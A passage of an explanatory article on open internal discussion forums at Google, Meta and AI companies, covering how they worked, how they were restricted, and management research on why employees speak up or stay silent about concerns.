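# Open internal discussion forums at tech companies and AI labs, and how they have been restricted

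## What open internal forums are and how companies restrict them

In December 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, read aloud at a company-wide meeting a question that had received 673 votes from employees. The employee who wrote it asked whether executives would return to frank answers or continue with "canned phrases or platitudes". Pichai called this good feedback but partly blamed employees who leaked to the press, because speakers become careful when they expect to be quoted outside the company (Business Insider, *Google CEO blames employee leaks to the press*, 2021).

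The meeting and the voting tool behind that exchange are open forums. An open forum is a company channel, meeting or tool where any employee can post messages or ask questions that most colleagues can see. Google built several in its early years, and other technology companies copied them. AI companies now describe similar habits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits constant communication with keeping its 2,500 employees aligned. Over the same years, and especially since 2019, companies have narrowed what employees may say in these forums and who may read them.

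An engineer who thinks that a system is dangerous, or that a safety test does not measure what the company claims, has to tell someone who can act on it. The engineer can post the concern on an open forum, where everyone can read it, or report it formally to a person whose job is to deal with it. What does the open forum do that the formal route does not, and where does it fall short?

### The main types

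The types differ in who takes part and, above all, in whether anyone has to reply. The table shows the usual arrangement, though details vary between companies.

| Forum | Who can post | Who can see | Do names show? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-hands with questions | Anyone in the company or unit, if time allows | Everyone at the meeting | Yes for spoken questions; it varies for written ones | Leaders usually answer, but choose what to take |
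| Question-voting tool | Any employee | The whole company | It varies | By custom, leaders answer the top questions |
| Meme board | Any employee | The whole company | Yes, at Google | No |
| Mailing list | Members of the list | Members of the list | Yes | No |
| Enterprise social network | Any employee, outside closed groups | Most colleagues | Usually | No |
| Open chat channel | Any employee who joins | Any employee who joins | Usually | No |
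| Open document | The author; readers add comments | Anyone with access, often the whole company | Usually | No, though authors often reply |

An all-hands is a meeting open to the whole company or unit, where employees can usually ask leaders questions. At Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg took questions from employees every week and live-streamed his answers to the ten or so with the most votes. He borrowed the practice from Google's all-hands, TGIF, according to The Verge's *Facebook leaks show Mark Zuckerberg defending his decisions to angry employees*. Google employees voted on questions through an internal tool called Dory.

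Voting ranks the questions and shows leaders how many people support each one, which is harder to dismiss than one person's complaint. The vote counts need careful interpretation, though. Fewer than 1% of Google's employees asked a question at TGIF in 2023, according to a company spokesperson cited in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Many more may have voted or listened, but the people who wrote the questions were a small and probably unusual part of the workforce.

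On a meme board, employees caption pictures, often to mock the company, and colleagues vote the memes up or down. Users of Google's board, Memegen, post under their work user names, according to a New York Times report that WRAL carried as *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*. Mailing lists are an older, plainer kind of forum, and Google had thousands of them in 2019, each with one main moderator who also had a regular job at the company.

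An enterprise social network is social media software for use inside an organization. Facebook, later renamed Meta, built one called Workplace, with posts and comments much like those on its public site. Chat programs such as Slack divide conversation into channels by team or subject, and any employee can join an open channel. Open documents let colleagues outside the author's team read a plan or a set of results and write objections in the margin. This is useful for technical work because readers see each objection next to the claim it disputes.

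### What employees bring to them

Employees use the same forums for quite different kinds of complaints. One kind is a technical doubt, a concern that a system or test is unsafe or does not work as claimed. At the end of August 2026, an employee of Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, used the company's security channel on Slack to urge it to take at least a few days to pentest new code (attack it deliberately to find weaknesses) before release. Andy Yen, the chief executive, replied in the channel that this was "bullshit and loser thinking", as Cox reported in *Manifestos, Fear, and ‘Loser Thinking’* (2026).

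An ethical objection is a concern that the company should not do something, even if the technology works. For example, at a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed the company's global affairs chief about its links to Leading the Future, a political spending group to which OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million. An employee described the meeting to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

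Complaints about pay and working conditions also take up a good deal of the time at all-hands meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that in spring 2024 Google's staff criticized Pichai and the finance chief, Ruth Porat, over pay after a quarter in which revenue rose 15%.

These complaints need different kinds of evidence. A test can often settle a technical doubt, and one engineer can be right about a fault that thousands of colleagues have missed. In a dispute over pay, management wants to know how many people are unhappy. The number of people who share an ethical objection doesn't show whether they are right, but a company that needs its engineers to build the product has reason to consider it.

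Companies seldom make these distinctions when they write their rules. Google presented its August 2019 community guidelines largely as a way to stop political arguments during working hours. In the same document, it told employees not to assume they had "the full story" about company projects and to avoid false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in its products. Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics* took this as an attempt to curb activism over projects such as a censored search engine for China. But the caution applies equally to an engineer who suspects a fault and cannot yet prove it, which is how most technical doubts start. MacSurfer also carried a complaint that the bosses wanted to stop workers from discussing workplace issues.

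Meta's rules of December 2022 raise the same difficulty. The company banned discussion at work of vaccine efficacy, pending legislation and elections, among other subjects, except by people whose jobs require it (Robison, 2022, *Meta bans staff from discussing ‘very disruptive’ topics*). But Meta's own products carry posts about vaccines and elections. Taken literally, the rules would let the responsible team discuss whether its systems handle vaccine claims badly, but an engineer on another team could not raise the problem in an open channel. It is unclear how often, if ever, Meta applied the rules this way.

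### How companies restrict them

A topic ban lists subjects that employees may not raise, and the list can grow. Meta had barred opinions about abortion from Workplace since 2019, Fortune (2022) reported. In May 2022 it still let employees discuss vaccinations and gun control there, according to Axios' *New spotlight on Meta's ban of workers' abortion posts* (2022). By that December Meta had banned both subjects. Lori Goler, its head of people, said the company had chosen topics that had been "very disruptive in the past", and acknowledged the trade-off that Meta would no longer allow every type of expression at work. Google made a narrower rule for Memegen in 2024. Business Insider saw a picture of a notice that the site was no place for "personal political opinions or statements".

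Moderation works post by post. Under Google's first explicit forum rules, from 2018, employees or volunteer moderators could flag a message for the human resources department to review, 9to5Google reported. A year later Google added a one-click flagging tool across its internal channels and a team to help enforce the guidelines. Other group members would not know about a flag, but it was not anonymous. Moderators could redirect a conversation or shut it down. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the new team would have to judge which debates counted as "raging" or "disruptive".

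Companies can go further and delete comments. In January 2025, Meta removed some employees' comments about a board member from Workplace. A member of its employee relations team reminded employees on the forum that "criticizing, or antagonizing our colleagues or Board members" broke the rules, according to HR Brew (2025). A rule this broad covers much more than insults, because employees who object to how a company is run are often criticizing the people who run it.

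A company can also leave posts alone but turn off reactions to them. At a Meta all-hands in early 2025, employees could not comment during the meeting or see the votes on questions, 9to5Mac reported. Google decided in 2024 to remove the downvote button and popularity figures from Memegen. Its moderators had called coordinated downvoting a "bullying tactic" during arguments over the war in Gaza, and Google said that employees found downvotes hurtful and the figures too competitive. More than 8,000 employees liked a post predicting that the changes would kill the site. Both sides had a point, because downvotes could bury a colleague's post and the popularity figures showed how many people agreed with the prediction.

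Filtering questions is a subtler restriction, since employees can still ask them and leaders still answer. In April 2024 Google replaced Dory with Ask, an AI tool that merges several questions into a summary. Employees could still read the original questions but could vote only on the summaries, which several complained were softer. Google denied this and said the tool reduced repetition. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company also said that twice as many employees were asking questions and voting as before. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that merging softened pointed questions. Zuckerberg made a similar change at Meta, where a poll now picked out the "main themes" of employees' questions. In audio that 404 Media obtained, he blamed leaks for the change. Meta also said it would skip questions whose answers might be "unproductive" if they leaked, The Independent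 reported.

Some companies close forums altogether. In September 2026 Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, shut down an internal anonymous forum around the time of a crisis on its board. Staff said their questions in Slack were going unanswered, according to *One Week After Board Crisis* (2026), an article on the news site WPNEWS.io. Anonymous forums let employees object without giving their names, so closing one probably most affects people who fear for their jobs.

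Need-to-know access, which limits information to people whose work requires it, takes effect before any of these measures. In May 2019, Google's chief lawyer emailed all staff a reminder of such rules and said the company had fired people for breaking them. Security is an obvious reason for the practice, but a colleague from another team who cannot open the test results will never find the mistake in them, and so will have no doubts to post.

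Finally, companies punish employees for what they post. A data scientist at Meta said in 2024 that the company had investigated her and cut off her access to internal systems for two months because she had written about the war in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Google told Business Insider in 2019 that it had no set penalties and would treat each breach of its guidelines case by case. This allows for leniency, but employees cannot know beforehand what penalty a post might bring.

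### Voice, silence and formal escalation

Workplace researchers use the term "employee voice" for speaking up with concerns, problems or suggestions that people could have kept to themselves. "Organizational silence" is when many people have concerns but withhold them. Proton may be an example. Cox spoke to eight current employees and one former employee, and found that many staff hesitated to criticize Yen's views even mildly, or to discuss engineering problems, for fear that he would berate them in front of everyone. Nine people cannot speak for a whole company, but Proton did not dispute the account and conceded that it had sometimes been "too blunt". The security channel stayed open throughout. Few objections in an open channel can therefore mean either that nobody is worried or that people are afraid of being publicly berated.

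A formal escalation route is a procedure that sends a concern to a named recipient who must consider and answer it, such as a safety committee that has to respond in writing within a fixed time. Such a route does not depend on votes or an executive's mood, but few colleagues see the concerns submitted through it. At Proton, Yen set up something closer to this for the opposite worry, an email address where employees could report anything that slowed the adoption of AI.

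### Four things a forum might do

Open forums might help with safety in four ways: employees can use them to find a problem, show how many people share a concern, get a decision-maker to answer, and leave a record. Whether forums help overall is too broad a question to test at once, so it is easier to take each function separately.

The more colleagues read a design or a set of results, the more likely it is that one of them will know why it is wrong. Need-to-know rules limit who can read the work, so they make problems harder to find. Forums also show how many people share a concern through votes, likes and replies, and hiding the counts makes this harder to see even if every post stays up. The number of people who share a concern matters less for a technical doubt than for the other kinds of complaint.

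In theory, open forums are good at getting answers from decision-makers, because the whole staff can see when an executive ignores a question with hundreds of votes. But the answers may contain little information, which was the subject of a question Pichai answered in December 2021. A forum also rarely obliges anyone to make a decision.

A record is a dated post that people can find later, when it may matter who knew of a fault and when. Colleagues can lose access to it if someone deletes the post or closes the channel. Outsiders usually see such records only when somebody leaks them, and most leaks are about conflict. A problem that an engineer raises and a colleague fixes the next day would hardly ever reach a newspaper, so press reports probably understate how often the forums work. Pichai made a related point in January 2021, when he said that dissent over AI at Google looked intense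 because the company was unusually transparent. "I take it as a sign that we allow for debate," he said, in Bloomberg News' *Google CEO says internal rancor over AI due to transparency* (2021). The argument was convenient for a chief executive, but it is true that a count of visible disputes cannot show which company has the most cause for them.

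## How Google's open forums worked, 1998 to 2017

Pichai had inherited the practice he was defending. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 and were holding TGIF by 1999. Engineers later built Dory and Memegen, neither of which began as a management plan for hearing complaints.

### The weekly meeting

TGIF stands for Thank Goodness It's Friday, although the meeting often took place on a Thursday. *You Get the Leadership You Inspire* (Conn, Saucedo and colleagues, 2019), a Stanford business school teaching case, describes the format. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, invited every employee to a meeting at the end of each week. They spent the first 30 minutes on news, launches and demonstrations of unreleased products. For the remaining 30 minutes, any employee could question them about almost anything, from phone features to election results.

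Manu Cornet, an engineer who joined in 2007 and drew cartoons about the company for his colleagues, described the meetings in *Google's corporate culture revealed through internal comics, Volume II* (2021). The leaders stood on a stage in a cafeteria at headquarters, and anyone could walk up to one of two microphones. Page and Brin answered questions from the audience and the top questions from Dory. An employee who got a vague answer could go to the microphone and press for a better one, as Cornet once did. These follow-up questions mattered because an executive can prepare a smooth reply to a written question but has less control over what a well-informed person asks next.

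The leaders also joked often. Schmidt recalled that he or Page would play the straight man while Brin took an idea to absurd lengths. Conn and colleagues present this humour as a way to reduce the risks of speaking openly to the whole staff. It probably did make awkward questions easier to ask, but a joke can also replace an answer, and Cornet thought Schmidt was practised at making interviewers believe he had answered their questions.

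The Stanford case relies heavily on Schmidt's own account, but two later critics of Google remember the meetings in much the same way. Cornet wrote that the founders answered candidly. In *How Google Blew Up Its Open Culture and Compromised Its Product* (2024), David Kiferbaum, who joined in 2015, recalled direct answers to probing questions. He also remembered that the confrontational questions from the floor came from the same few people each week.

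### Dory

Dory came out of Google's many technical talks. As audiences grew, there was never enough time for questions. Staff in other offices found it hard to take part, and nobody could be sure that people were asking the best questions. Digital Trends' *Google Moderator Finds the Best Questions* names Taliver Heath as the engineer behind the tool. He built it in the part of his working week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, and it is named after the inquisitive fish in *Finding Nemo*.

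The speaker or moderator of a talk could take questions in order of their votes. Employees could vote questions down as well as up, Cornet wrote. The company soon adopted the tool for its weekly all-hands meeting, according to Google (2008). It announced a free public version, called Google Moderator, in September 2008.

Dory showed who had asked each question, at least by default. Nakashima reported in *Google CEO Pichai cancels 'town hall' on gender dispute* (2017) that screenshots of Dory questions leaked in August 2017 with names attached. Colleagues could therefore judge a question partly by who had written it, and find that person to discuss it. The whole company could also see when a junior engineer questioned a senior executive's project.

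Accounts differ slightly on how strictly leaders followed the ranking. Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg, a former head of products, wrote in *How Google Works* (2014) that Page and Brin took the toughest questions without cherry-picking, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Fortune (2024) reported only that leaders "usually" answered the top-voted questions, which is the safer claim.

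### Memegen

Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, two Google engineers, created Memegen in October 2010. Its home page showed the memes with the most upvotes from the past day. McMillen explained in *Downvotes & Dislikes Considered Harmful* (2021) that every few minutes a program updated each meme's scores for the hour, day, month and all time. A post therefore had about a day to catch people's attention before newer ones replaced it on the page.

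McMillen called adding downvotes to Memegen his "single greatest mistake". Most memes received mostly upvotes, so a small group that disliked one post could easily keep it off the page of most popular memes. He also pointed out that nobody knew what a downvote meant, since it could mark a post as offensive, duplicate, off topic or not funny. He recommended counting only upvotes and leaving offensive posts to human moderators. When Google removed the downvote button three years later, employees accused it of trying to kill the site, even though McMillen, the site's co-creator, had publicly argued for that change, but he had not asked Google to hide the popularity figures.

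Jeff Kaufman, who joined Google in about 2012, wrote in *Meme Dialects* (2022) that the list of highly upvoted memes gave "one of the best overviews of company-internal news", though he had expected memes to crowd out better discussion. Employees also used the site during TGIF, WRAL reported, posting and voting on reactions while Page and Brin were still speaking. This let executives see almost at once whether the staff believed an answer.

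The format suited complaints better than detailed explanations. Kaufman described how a picture of a man in an ugly brown cap came to stand for a particular kind of selfish or unreliable behaviour, until the cap alone was enough to convey it. Employees could use it to tell thousands of people that a team had let them down, but could hardly use it to explain why a test gave the wrong result, and a newcomer might not understand it at all.

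### Lists, code and documents

Longer arguments took place on mailing lists and on an internal version of Google Plus, the company's social network. According to *Google, Inc* (Kearney, 2016), a legal memo for the US labor regulator, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), any of about 60,000 employees worldwide could post on the internal network about any subject, work-related or not. Employees could also set up their own lists, and some groups had narrow purposes, such as discussing the company's diversity programmes.

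Google shared a great deal of internal information with its staff, which gave them much to discuss. Laszlo Bock, then its head of personnel, told HR Magazine in *HR at Google* (2015) that engineers could open almost the entire code base on their first day, and that all employees could see the presentation given to the board of directors. The company's intranet held product plans, launch plans, status reports and the goals of every team and employee, according to *Work Rules! (Notes)*, a reader's summary of Bock's 2015 book. Bock's principle was "default to open", meaning that anyone who wanted to restrict information needed a good reason.

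Engineers who could read the code could not change it on their own. At least one other engineer had to review each change, and one of the code's owners had to approve it, as Cornet explained in *Google's corporate culture revealed through internal comics, Volume I* (2018). For technical doubts, review was stronger than any forum because a reviewer could hold up a change until the author dealt with an objection. But an author in a hurry could agree to fix a problem later and leave a note in the code with their name on it. Both people then often forgot, and by Cornet's account the code was full of such notes.

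### The case for openness

Conn and colleagues write that the founders and Schmidt wanted to avoid the secretive habits of older technology firms and made it a priority to share as much as they sensibly could. Bock argued more practically that if a company hires good people, they will make better decisions when they know what is going on, and that teams will duplicate less work when they can see what other teams are doing. He added that employees had an obligation to make their voices heard. Schmidt and Rosenberg likewise wrote of an "obligation to dissent".

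In a passage that Kiferbaum quotes, they wrote that leaders must make it safe to tell the truth, and that when someone promptly reports that a project is going wrong, the process is working. This is the right attitude for a company that wants to hear about faults, but it is demanding for executives, who have to welcome bad news in front of everyone.

Google's internal openness depended on employees not leaking what they learned. Bock wrote that about once or twice a year there was a serious leak, and Google fired the person responsible and told everyone what had happened. After one employee leaked the specifications of an unreleased phone, the vice presidents showed them to the whole staff at an all-hands meeting instead of restricting access. This approach worked as long as leaks were rare and exposed product information rather than the employees themselves.

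### What the votes measured

In its 2008 announcement, Google promised that voting would bring up the "most popular and relevant" questions, but a question can be very popular without being relevant.

Suppose a company is about to sell a device whose battery may catch fire, and only 40 specialists understand why. One of them submits a question about it, and all 40 vote for it. Another employee asks why this year's bonus is smaller. That question matters to 4,000 people, and 400 of them vote for it. Leaders have 30 minutes, enough to answer the ten questions with the most votes. If nine other questions also get more than 40 votes, they won't get to the one about the battery.

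If the fault has a 20% chance of causing $50 million of harm, the expected loss is $10 million. The smaller bonus costs 4,000 people $500 each, or $2 million in total.

| Invented question | People who understand or care | Votes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fault | 40 | 40 | $10 million |
| Smaller bonus | 4,000 | 400 | $2 million |

Votes measure how many people are interested in a question, regardless of its severity. The battery question is five times as serious but gets a tenth of the votes. If the possible harm were ten times greater, it would still get 40 votes, because no more people would understand it.

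If each of the 40 specialists persuades ten colleagues to vote, the question gets 440 votes and goes to the top, although the ranking then partly measures how well they campaign. If the tool subtracts downvotes, 30 people on the product team could cut the question's score from 40 to 10. The simplest remedy was the microphone, because a single specialist could ask about the battery without needing any votes. Cornet wrote that Google later stopped taking live questions at TGIF, on the ground that they were unfair to staff watching remotely. That reason had some merit, but the microphone was probably more valuable than the voting tool for raising a technical doubt.

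Minor subjects could set off large arguments at Google because everyone could have an opinion on them. In 2008 a cafeteria menu offered a "Free Tibet Goji-Chocolate Crème Pie", and an employee emailed Page threatening to quit unless he got an explanation. The message went round the whole company and quickly drew more than 100 replies, some from people angry about the name and others worried about the chef's freedom of speech. Geier's *That time Google employees went to war over pie* (2015), which retells the episode from Bock's book, describes it as the most intense argument in Google's history.

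### Whether protest changed decisions

There is little firm evidence that internal protest changed a company decision in these years. One possible case is from February 2015, when Google warned on a Tuesday that blogs showing nudity on Blogger, its blogging service, would become private from March 23, then dropped the plan by Friday. CNNMoney (2015) reported that Google said it had acted on feedback about the sudden change for long-standing accounts and the harm to people who used explicit material to express their identities. KSL's *Google's Blogger reverses porn policy after user backlash* also credits users. Employees may well have objected too, but nothing in Google's explanation shows that they changed the decision.

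There is better evidence that open notices helped people find and fix a technical problem. Schmidt and Rosenberg describe how Page pinned badly targeted advertisements to a kitchen noticeboard one Friday, with a note that they "suck". By Monday, according to SuperSummary, the engineer Jeff Dean and four colleagues, none of whom worked on advertising, had analysed the fault and built a prototype fix. Their idea became the basis of Google's main advertising system. If only the advertising team had been able to see the problem, Google would have missed this solution. But Page was a founder, and a junior employee's note might have stayed on the board much longer.

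Employees who complained about the forums sometimes met resistance. In August 2015 a senior vice president appealed for civility on internal Google Plus. An engineer asked whether criticizing "social justice" articles broke any rule and, if so, whether Google would publish a list of banned opinions. The vice president replied that asking for a rule book missed the point and added, "don't do what you're doing here." Google then gave the engineer a final written warning. Kearney concluded that the warning was unlawful because the engineer was raising a shared concern about working conditions. Kearney also concluded that some of Google's conduct rules were too broad.

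Complaints also came from the other side. Cory Altheide, a security engineer who left in January 2016, wrote that HR staff and a senior vice president had pressed him to stop posting in favour of diversity, according to Slashdot's *Ex-Google Employee's Memo Says Executives Shut Down Pro-Diversity Discussions*. Each side therefore had some reason to think that management was protecting the other, though both accounts come from people in dispute with Google. In the first case, however, the company admitted that it had disciplined the engineer for the comments.

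### The Damore memo

In June 2017 James Damore, a software engineer, attended a Google diversity summit. He then wrote a memo criticizing the company's diversity programmes, especially those for women, and sent it to the organizers through their feedback form. On July 2 he posted it to "coffeebeans", the discussion group for diversity programmes. Over the next month he showed it to other colleagues and often worked their suggestions into the text. On August 3 he posted it to "skeptics", a larger group, according to the NLRB (2018).

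Damore argued that Google had a left-leaning "monoculture" in which colleagues shamed people with other views into silence. He criticized particular programmes and suggested changes. He also claimed that biological differences probably explained part of the gender gap in technology. He wrote that women were on average more prone to neuroticism, and that men's IQ scores varied more, so more men had the very highest scores. He added that such averages did not apply to every individual. In an interview published as Fortune's *Fired Google Engineer* (2017), he later said that the company's culture had prompted him to write the memo.

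Many employees complained to the personnel department, and at least two women withdrew from the hiring process for engineering jobs, citing the memo. One employee emailed Damore a promise to hound him "until one of us is fired", and Google gave that employee a final warning. On Memegen, staff posted memes supporting their female colleagues, many of them from a revived campaign to add more women and minorities to the site's stock pictures (Zarya, *These Memes Show How Google Employees Responded to the Anti-Diversity Memo*, 2017).

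The memo became public on Saturday, August 5. Motherboard reported on it first and Gizmodo published the full text, according to Etman's *Google employee's leaked anti-diversity memo sparks evaluation of tech culture* (2017). Google fired Damore two days later. In a letter to staff, reprinted in Gajanan's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai's Letter About the Controversial Anti-Diversity Memo* (2017), Pichai wrote that much of the memo was fair to debate, including its criticism of Google's training and of the role of ideology at work. But he wrote that Damore had broken the code of conduct by suggesting that some colleagues' traits made them biologically less suited to their jobs.

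Damore complained to the NLRB. Its lawyer Jayme Sophir concluded on January 16, 2018 that much of the memo was probably protected by law, but that Google had fired him only for discriminatory statements, which were not protected. Damore withdrew the complaint that month to concentrate on a lawsuit, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. He dropped the suit in 2020. Google's script for the dismissal separated the offending passages from the rest, which the vice president's rebuke two years earlier had not done. The NLRB also held that Damore had made the discord worse by deliberately seeking a larger audience, though reaching more readers is the main reason to use an open forum. That reasoning concerned statements the NLRB considered harassment, so it would not automatically apply to an engineer warning about a fault.

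Pichai cut short a holiday and called an all-hands for Thursday, August 10. Employees submitted questions through Dory. In one highly ranked question, an employee asked how to counter the impression that Google lowered its hiring standards for minorities. In another, a self-described moderate conservative who was scared to share their beliefs asked how leaders would make such employees feel accepted.

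Then the questions leaked, and Pichai cancelled the meeting about an hour before it was due to start. In an email printed in BuzzFeed News' *Google Canceled Its Meeting About The "Anti-Diversity Memo" Because Employees Got Doxxed*, he explained that employees were writing to him because they feared being exposed for asking a question. BuzzFeed News, citing Recode, reported that right-wing sites had shown the questions with the askers' names, but a Google spokeswoman told Nakashima that screenshots with names had leaked and nobody had yet published them. One site did publish the names and job titles of people who had allegedly called for Damore's dismissal, and a graphic showing the Twitter profiles of gay, lesbian and transgender employees drew hundreds of hostile comments.

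Management learned that week that a leak could now endanger employees as well as products, and that it could no longer expect a company-wide meeting to stay private. Pichai promised several other forums where people could "feel comfortable to speak freely". Conservative employees had seen a colleague lose his job over a memo that he had shared on company lists for a month, and Pichai's assurance that most of it was fair to debate can't have reassured them much. Employees on the other side had seen strangers circulate their colleagues' names for abuse. None of these people had questioned a product's safety, but an engineer who wanted to would have had to use the same list of questions, with their name attached.

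## What research found about speaking up and about internal social networks

In August 2017, any Google employee could ask the chief executive a question, but some were too worried about exposure to do so. Long before Dory or Slack existed, researchers were studying why employees stay silent even when they have a way to speak up. They worked mostly in banks, consulting firms, restaurants and hospitals. Hardly any of them studied engineers who doubt a safety test, so applying their results to technical risk requires some caution.

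### Leaving, speaking up or keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who see an organization getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers learn from a resignation that something is wrong, but they can learn what the problem is from a complaint. Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there longer and give their complaints more time to have an effect.

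An open forum makes it easier to complain, so it ought to keep some of these critics from leaving, though this may depend on their managers. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) used data from 136 restaurants over two periods and found that the relationship between speaking up and departures varied with how able and willing managers seemed to make changes. Employees whose complaints never lead to changes may reasonably decide to look for another job.

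Many people neither leave nor complain. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management professors at New York University, published a theory of this "organizational silence" in 2000. They blamed managers' dislike of criticism, especially from subordinates, and beliefs that managers seldom state openly: that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who believe these things ask for little feedback and treat objections as resistance to change. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of the paper, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

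Morrison and Milliken's theory implies that open forums can strengthen a belief that speaking up is unsafe, even if the belief is wrong. Employees decide together whether it is safe to speak, often from second-hand information, and their shared belief grows stronger the more they talk to each other. In their example, an employee criticizes something and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues conclude that the criticism was the reason, which may be untrue, and the story spreads.

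A company-wide channel can spread such lessons much faster. When Proton's chief executive dismissed a request for security testing in front of the staff, everyone who read the exchange learned how he might treat the next request. An executive who publicly thanked an engineer for bad news would presumably teach the opposite lesson. However, Morrison and Milliken thought that employees who distrusted a system would be slow to believe it had changed.

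### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each to find out what they were keeping to themselves. The researchers recruited them from part-time MBA classes at a large city university. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for an average of four years.

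Thirty-four of the 40 remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. Most gave more than one reason for keeping quiet, so the shares in the table overlap.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking like a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
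| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned punishment, but with so few interviews the difference means little. A striking number of the fears were about colleagues' opinions. A company that promises not to fire anyone for raising a concern still can't guarantee that colleagues will want to work with that person. Several employees said they needed goodwill to get information and cooperation, so a reputation as a troublemaker would make their jobs harder.

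The subjects they avoided included technical ones. Just over a third had kept quiet about problems with how their organization worked or performed, or about ways to improve it. "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything," said a man at a non-profit, referring to the directors of its projects. However, most of those who spoke up selectively were willing to discuss particular tasks or projects but avoided wider questions about the organization. By analogy, an engineer might readily report a bug but hesitate to say that the whole testing programme is unsound.

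Employees may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking up or because they think it would be futile, and these two reasons need different remedies. Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to speak with weighing the expected benefits against the expected harms. In an invented example, an engineer values fixing a fault at 100 points and thinks a post has a 20% chance of getting it fixed, so the expected benefit is 20 points. She keeps quiet if she expects 30 points' worth of trouble with her boss, but posts if the company's protection for critics reduces that to 10 points.

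Her colleague isn't afraid of anyone. He would lose only the hour spent writing, which he values at 2 points, but he has seen managers ignore such posts for years and puts his chance of success at 1%. His expected benefit is 1 point, so he keeps quiet too. Anonymity and rules against retaliation would make no difference to him, because what he needs is to see managers act on what people post.

Milliken and colleagues pointed out that frightened people remember bad outcomes more easily and so tend to overestimate the danger. But their interviews also contained a clear case of futility over a technical problem. A man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues shared his frustration with a faulty part of a system, and that nobody at the responsible office in Texas was responding.

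Later research also suggests that fear only partly explains silence. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They ran a laboratory experiment and surveyed healthcare workers and a second group from a wide range of industries.

### Unspoken rules

Employees may also keep quiet without any threat or bad experience. The researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson collected interviews with more than 230 employees from all levels, regions and functions of a large multinational high-tech company about times when they had and hadn't spoken up to someone more senior. Edmondson wrote in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that people held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. This surprised her more than their reluctance to discuss harassment or a supervisor's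 competence, because a good suggestion ought to be welcome.

The two researchers explained this by what they called implicit voice theories, beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted. After the interviews, Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used a survey to check whether employees elsewhere held similar beliefs. In two further studies they developed questions to measure five of them, and showed that the answers helped predict silence even after they allowed for other known causes. The beliefs were roughly these:

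- A boss will take criticism of a process or product as personal criticism.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Posting on an open forum can break several of these rules at once. An employee who posts about a faulty test goes over the boss's head, and the boss may first learn of the fault at the same time as thousands of other readers. Some employees who would mention it in private will therefore say nothing on the forum, even if the company's written policy is tolerant. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the two researchers as saying that reluctance sometimes feels less like intense fear than "a sense of inappropriateness". People who feel this way may never report being afraid in a survey.

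The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is probably the most harmful one for technical doubts. The person who first notices an odd result may not have the time, access or expertise to explain it. If that person waits for proof, colleagues who could have supplied it never hear about the result. Waiting does spare colleagues many false alarms, and it sounds like good scientific practice.

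Edmondson's broader research offers some evidence that this can change. She defines "psychological safety" as a climate in which people expect to be able to speak up without punishment or embarrassment. In her early studies of hospital nursing teams, members of the best teams felt able to report medical errors and learn from them, while nurses in less effective teams kept quiet about errors they saw. These studies are closer to technical risk than most research on voice, since an unreported error can injure a patient. According to HR Magazine, Enno Siemsen and colleagues found that psychological safety helped people in US manufacturing and service companies speak up even when they had little confidence in their own knowledge, which is the position of an engineer with a half-formed doubt.

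Google spent four years studying what made its teams perform well and found that psychological safety mattered most. But a team is a small group of people who know each other. An engineer may trust eight teammates and still not want to risk being wrong in front of 60,000 people, so a company with many safe teams can have a forum that few people dare to use.

Senior leaders' behaviour also matters. For *Speaking up to higher-ups*, Detert and Linda Treviño held 89 interviews with employees at several levels of a high-tech multinational. They chose two manufacturing and two research and development units that had scored very differently on a company survey's questions about speaking up. Leaders at every level from direct supervisor to senior manager influenced whether people thought they could speak up. A good team leader may therefore be unable to make up for an executive who mocks questions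 at an all-hands.

### Telling the boss or telling colleagues

Burris et al. (2022) found that 49 of 57 academic articles on voice (speaking up) from 2008 to 2021 gave its benefits for a group or organization as a main reason to study it. Yet few researchers had checked whether groups whose members speak up do better. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) tested this and found that it depended on whom people spoke to.

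The researchers began with an online survey of people who had taken executive MBA courses, and got 117 usable replies from 227 eligible people. Each respondent described occasions when they had spoken up to their own boss, to another manager and to a coworker, and explained why. The researchers coded the answers. The last row of the table covers only cases in which they could work out the order of the conversations.

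| What people's accounts showed | Own boss | Another manager | Coworker |
|---|---|---|---|
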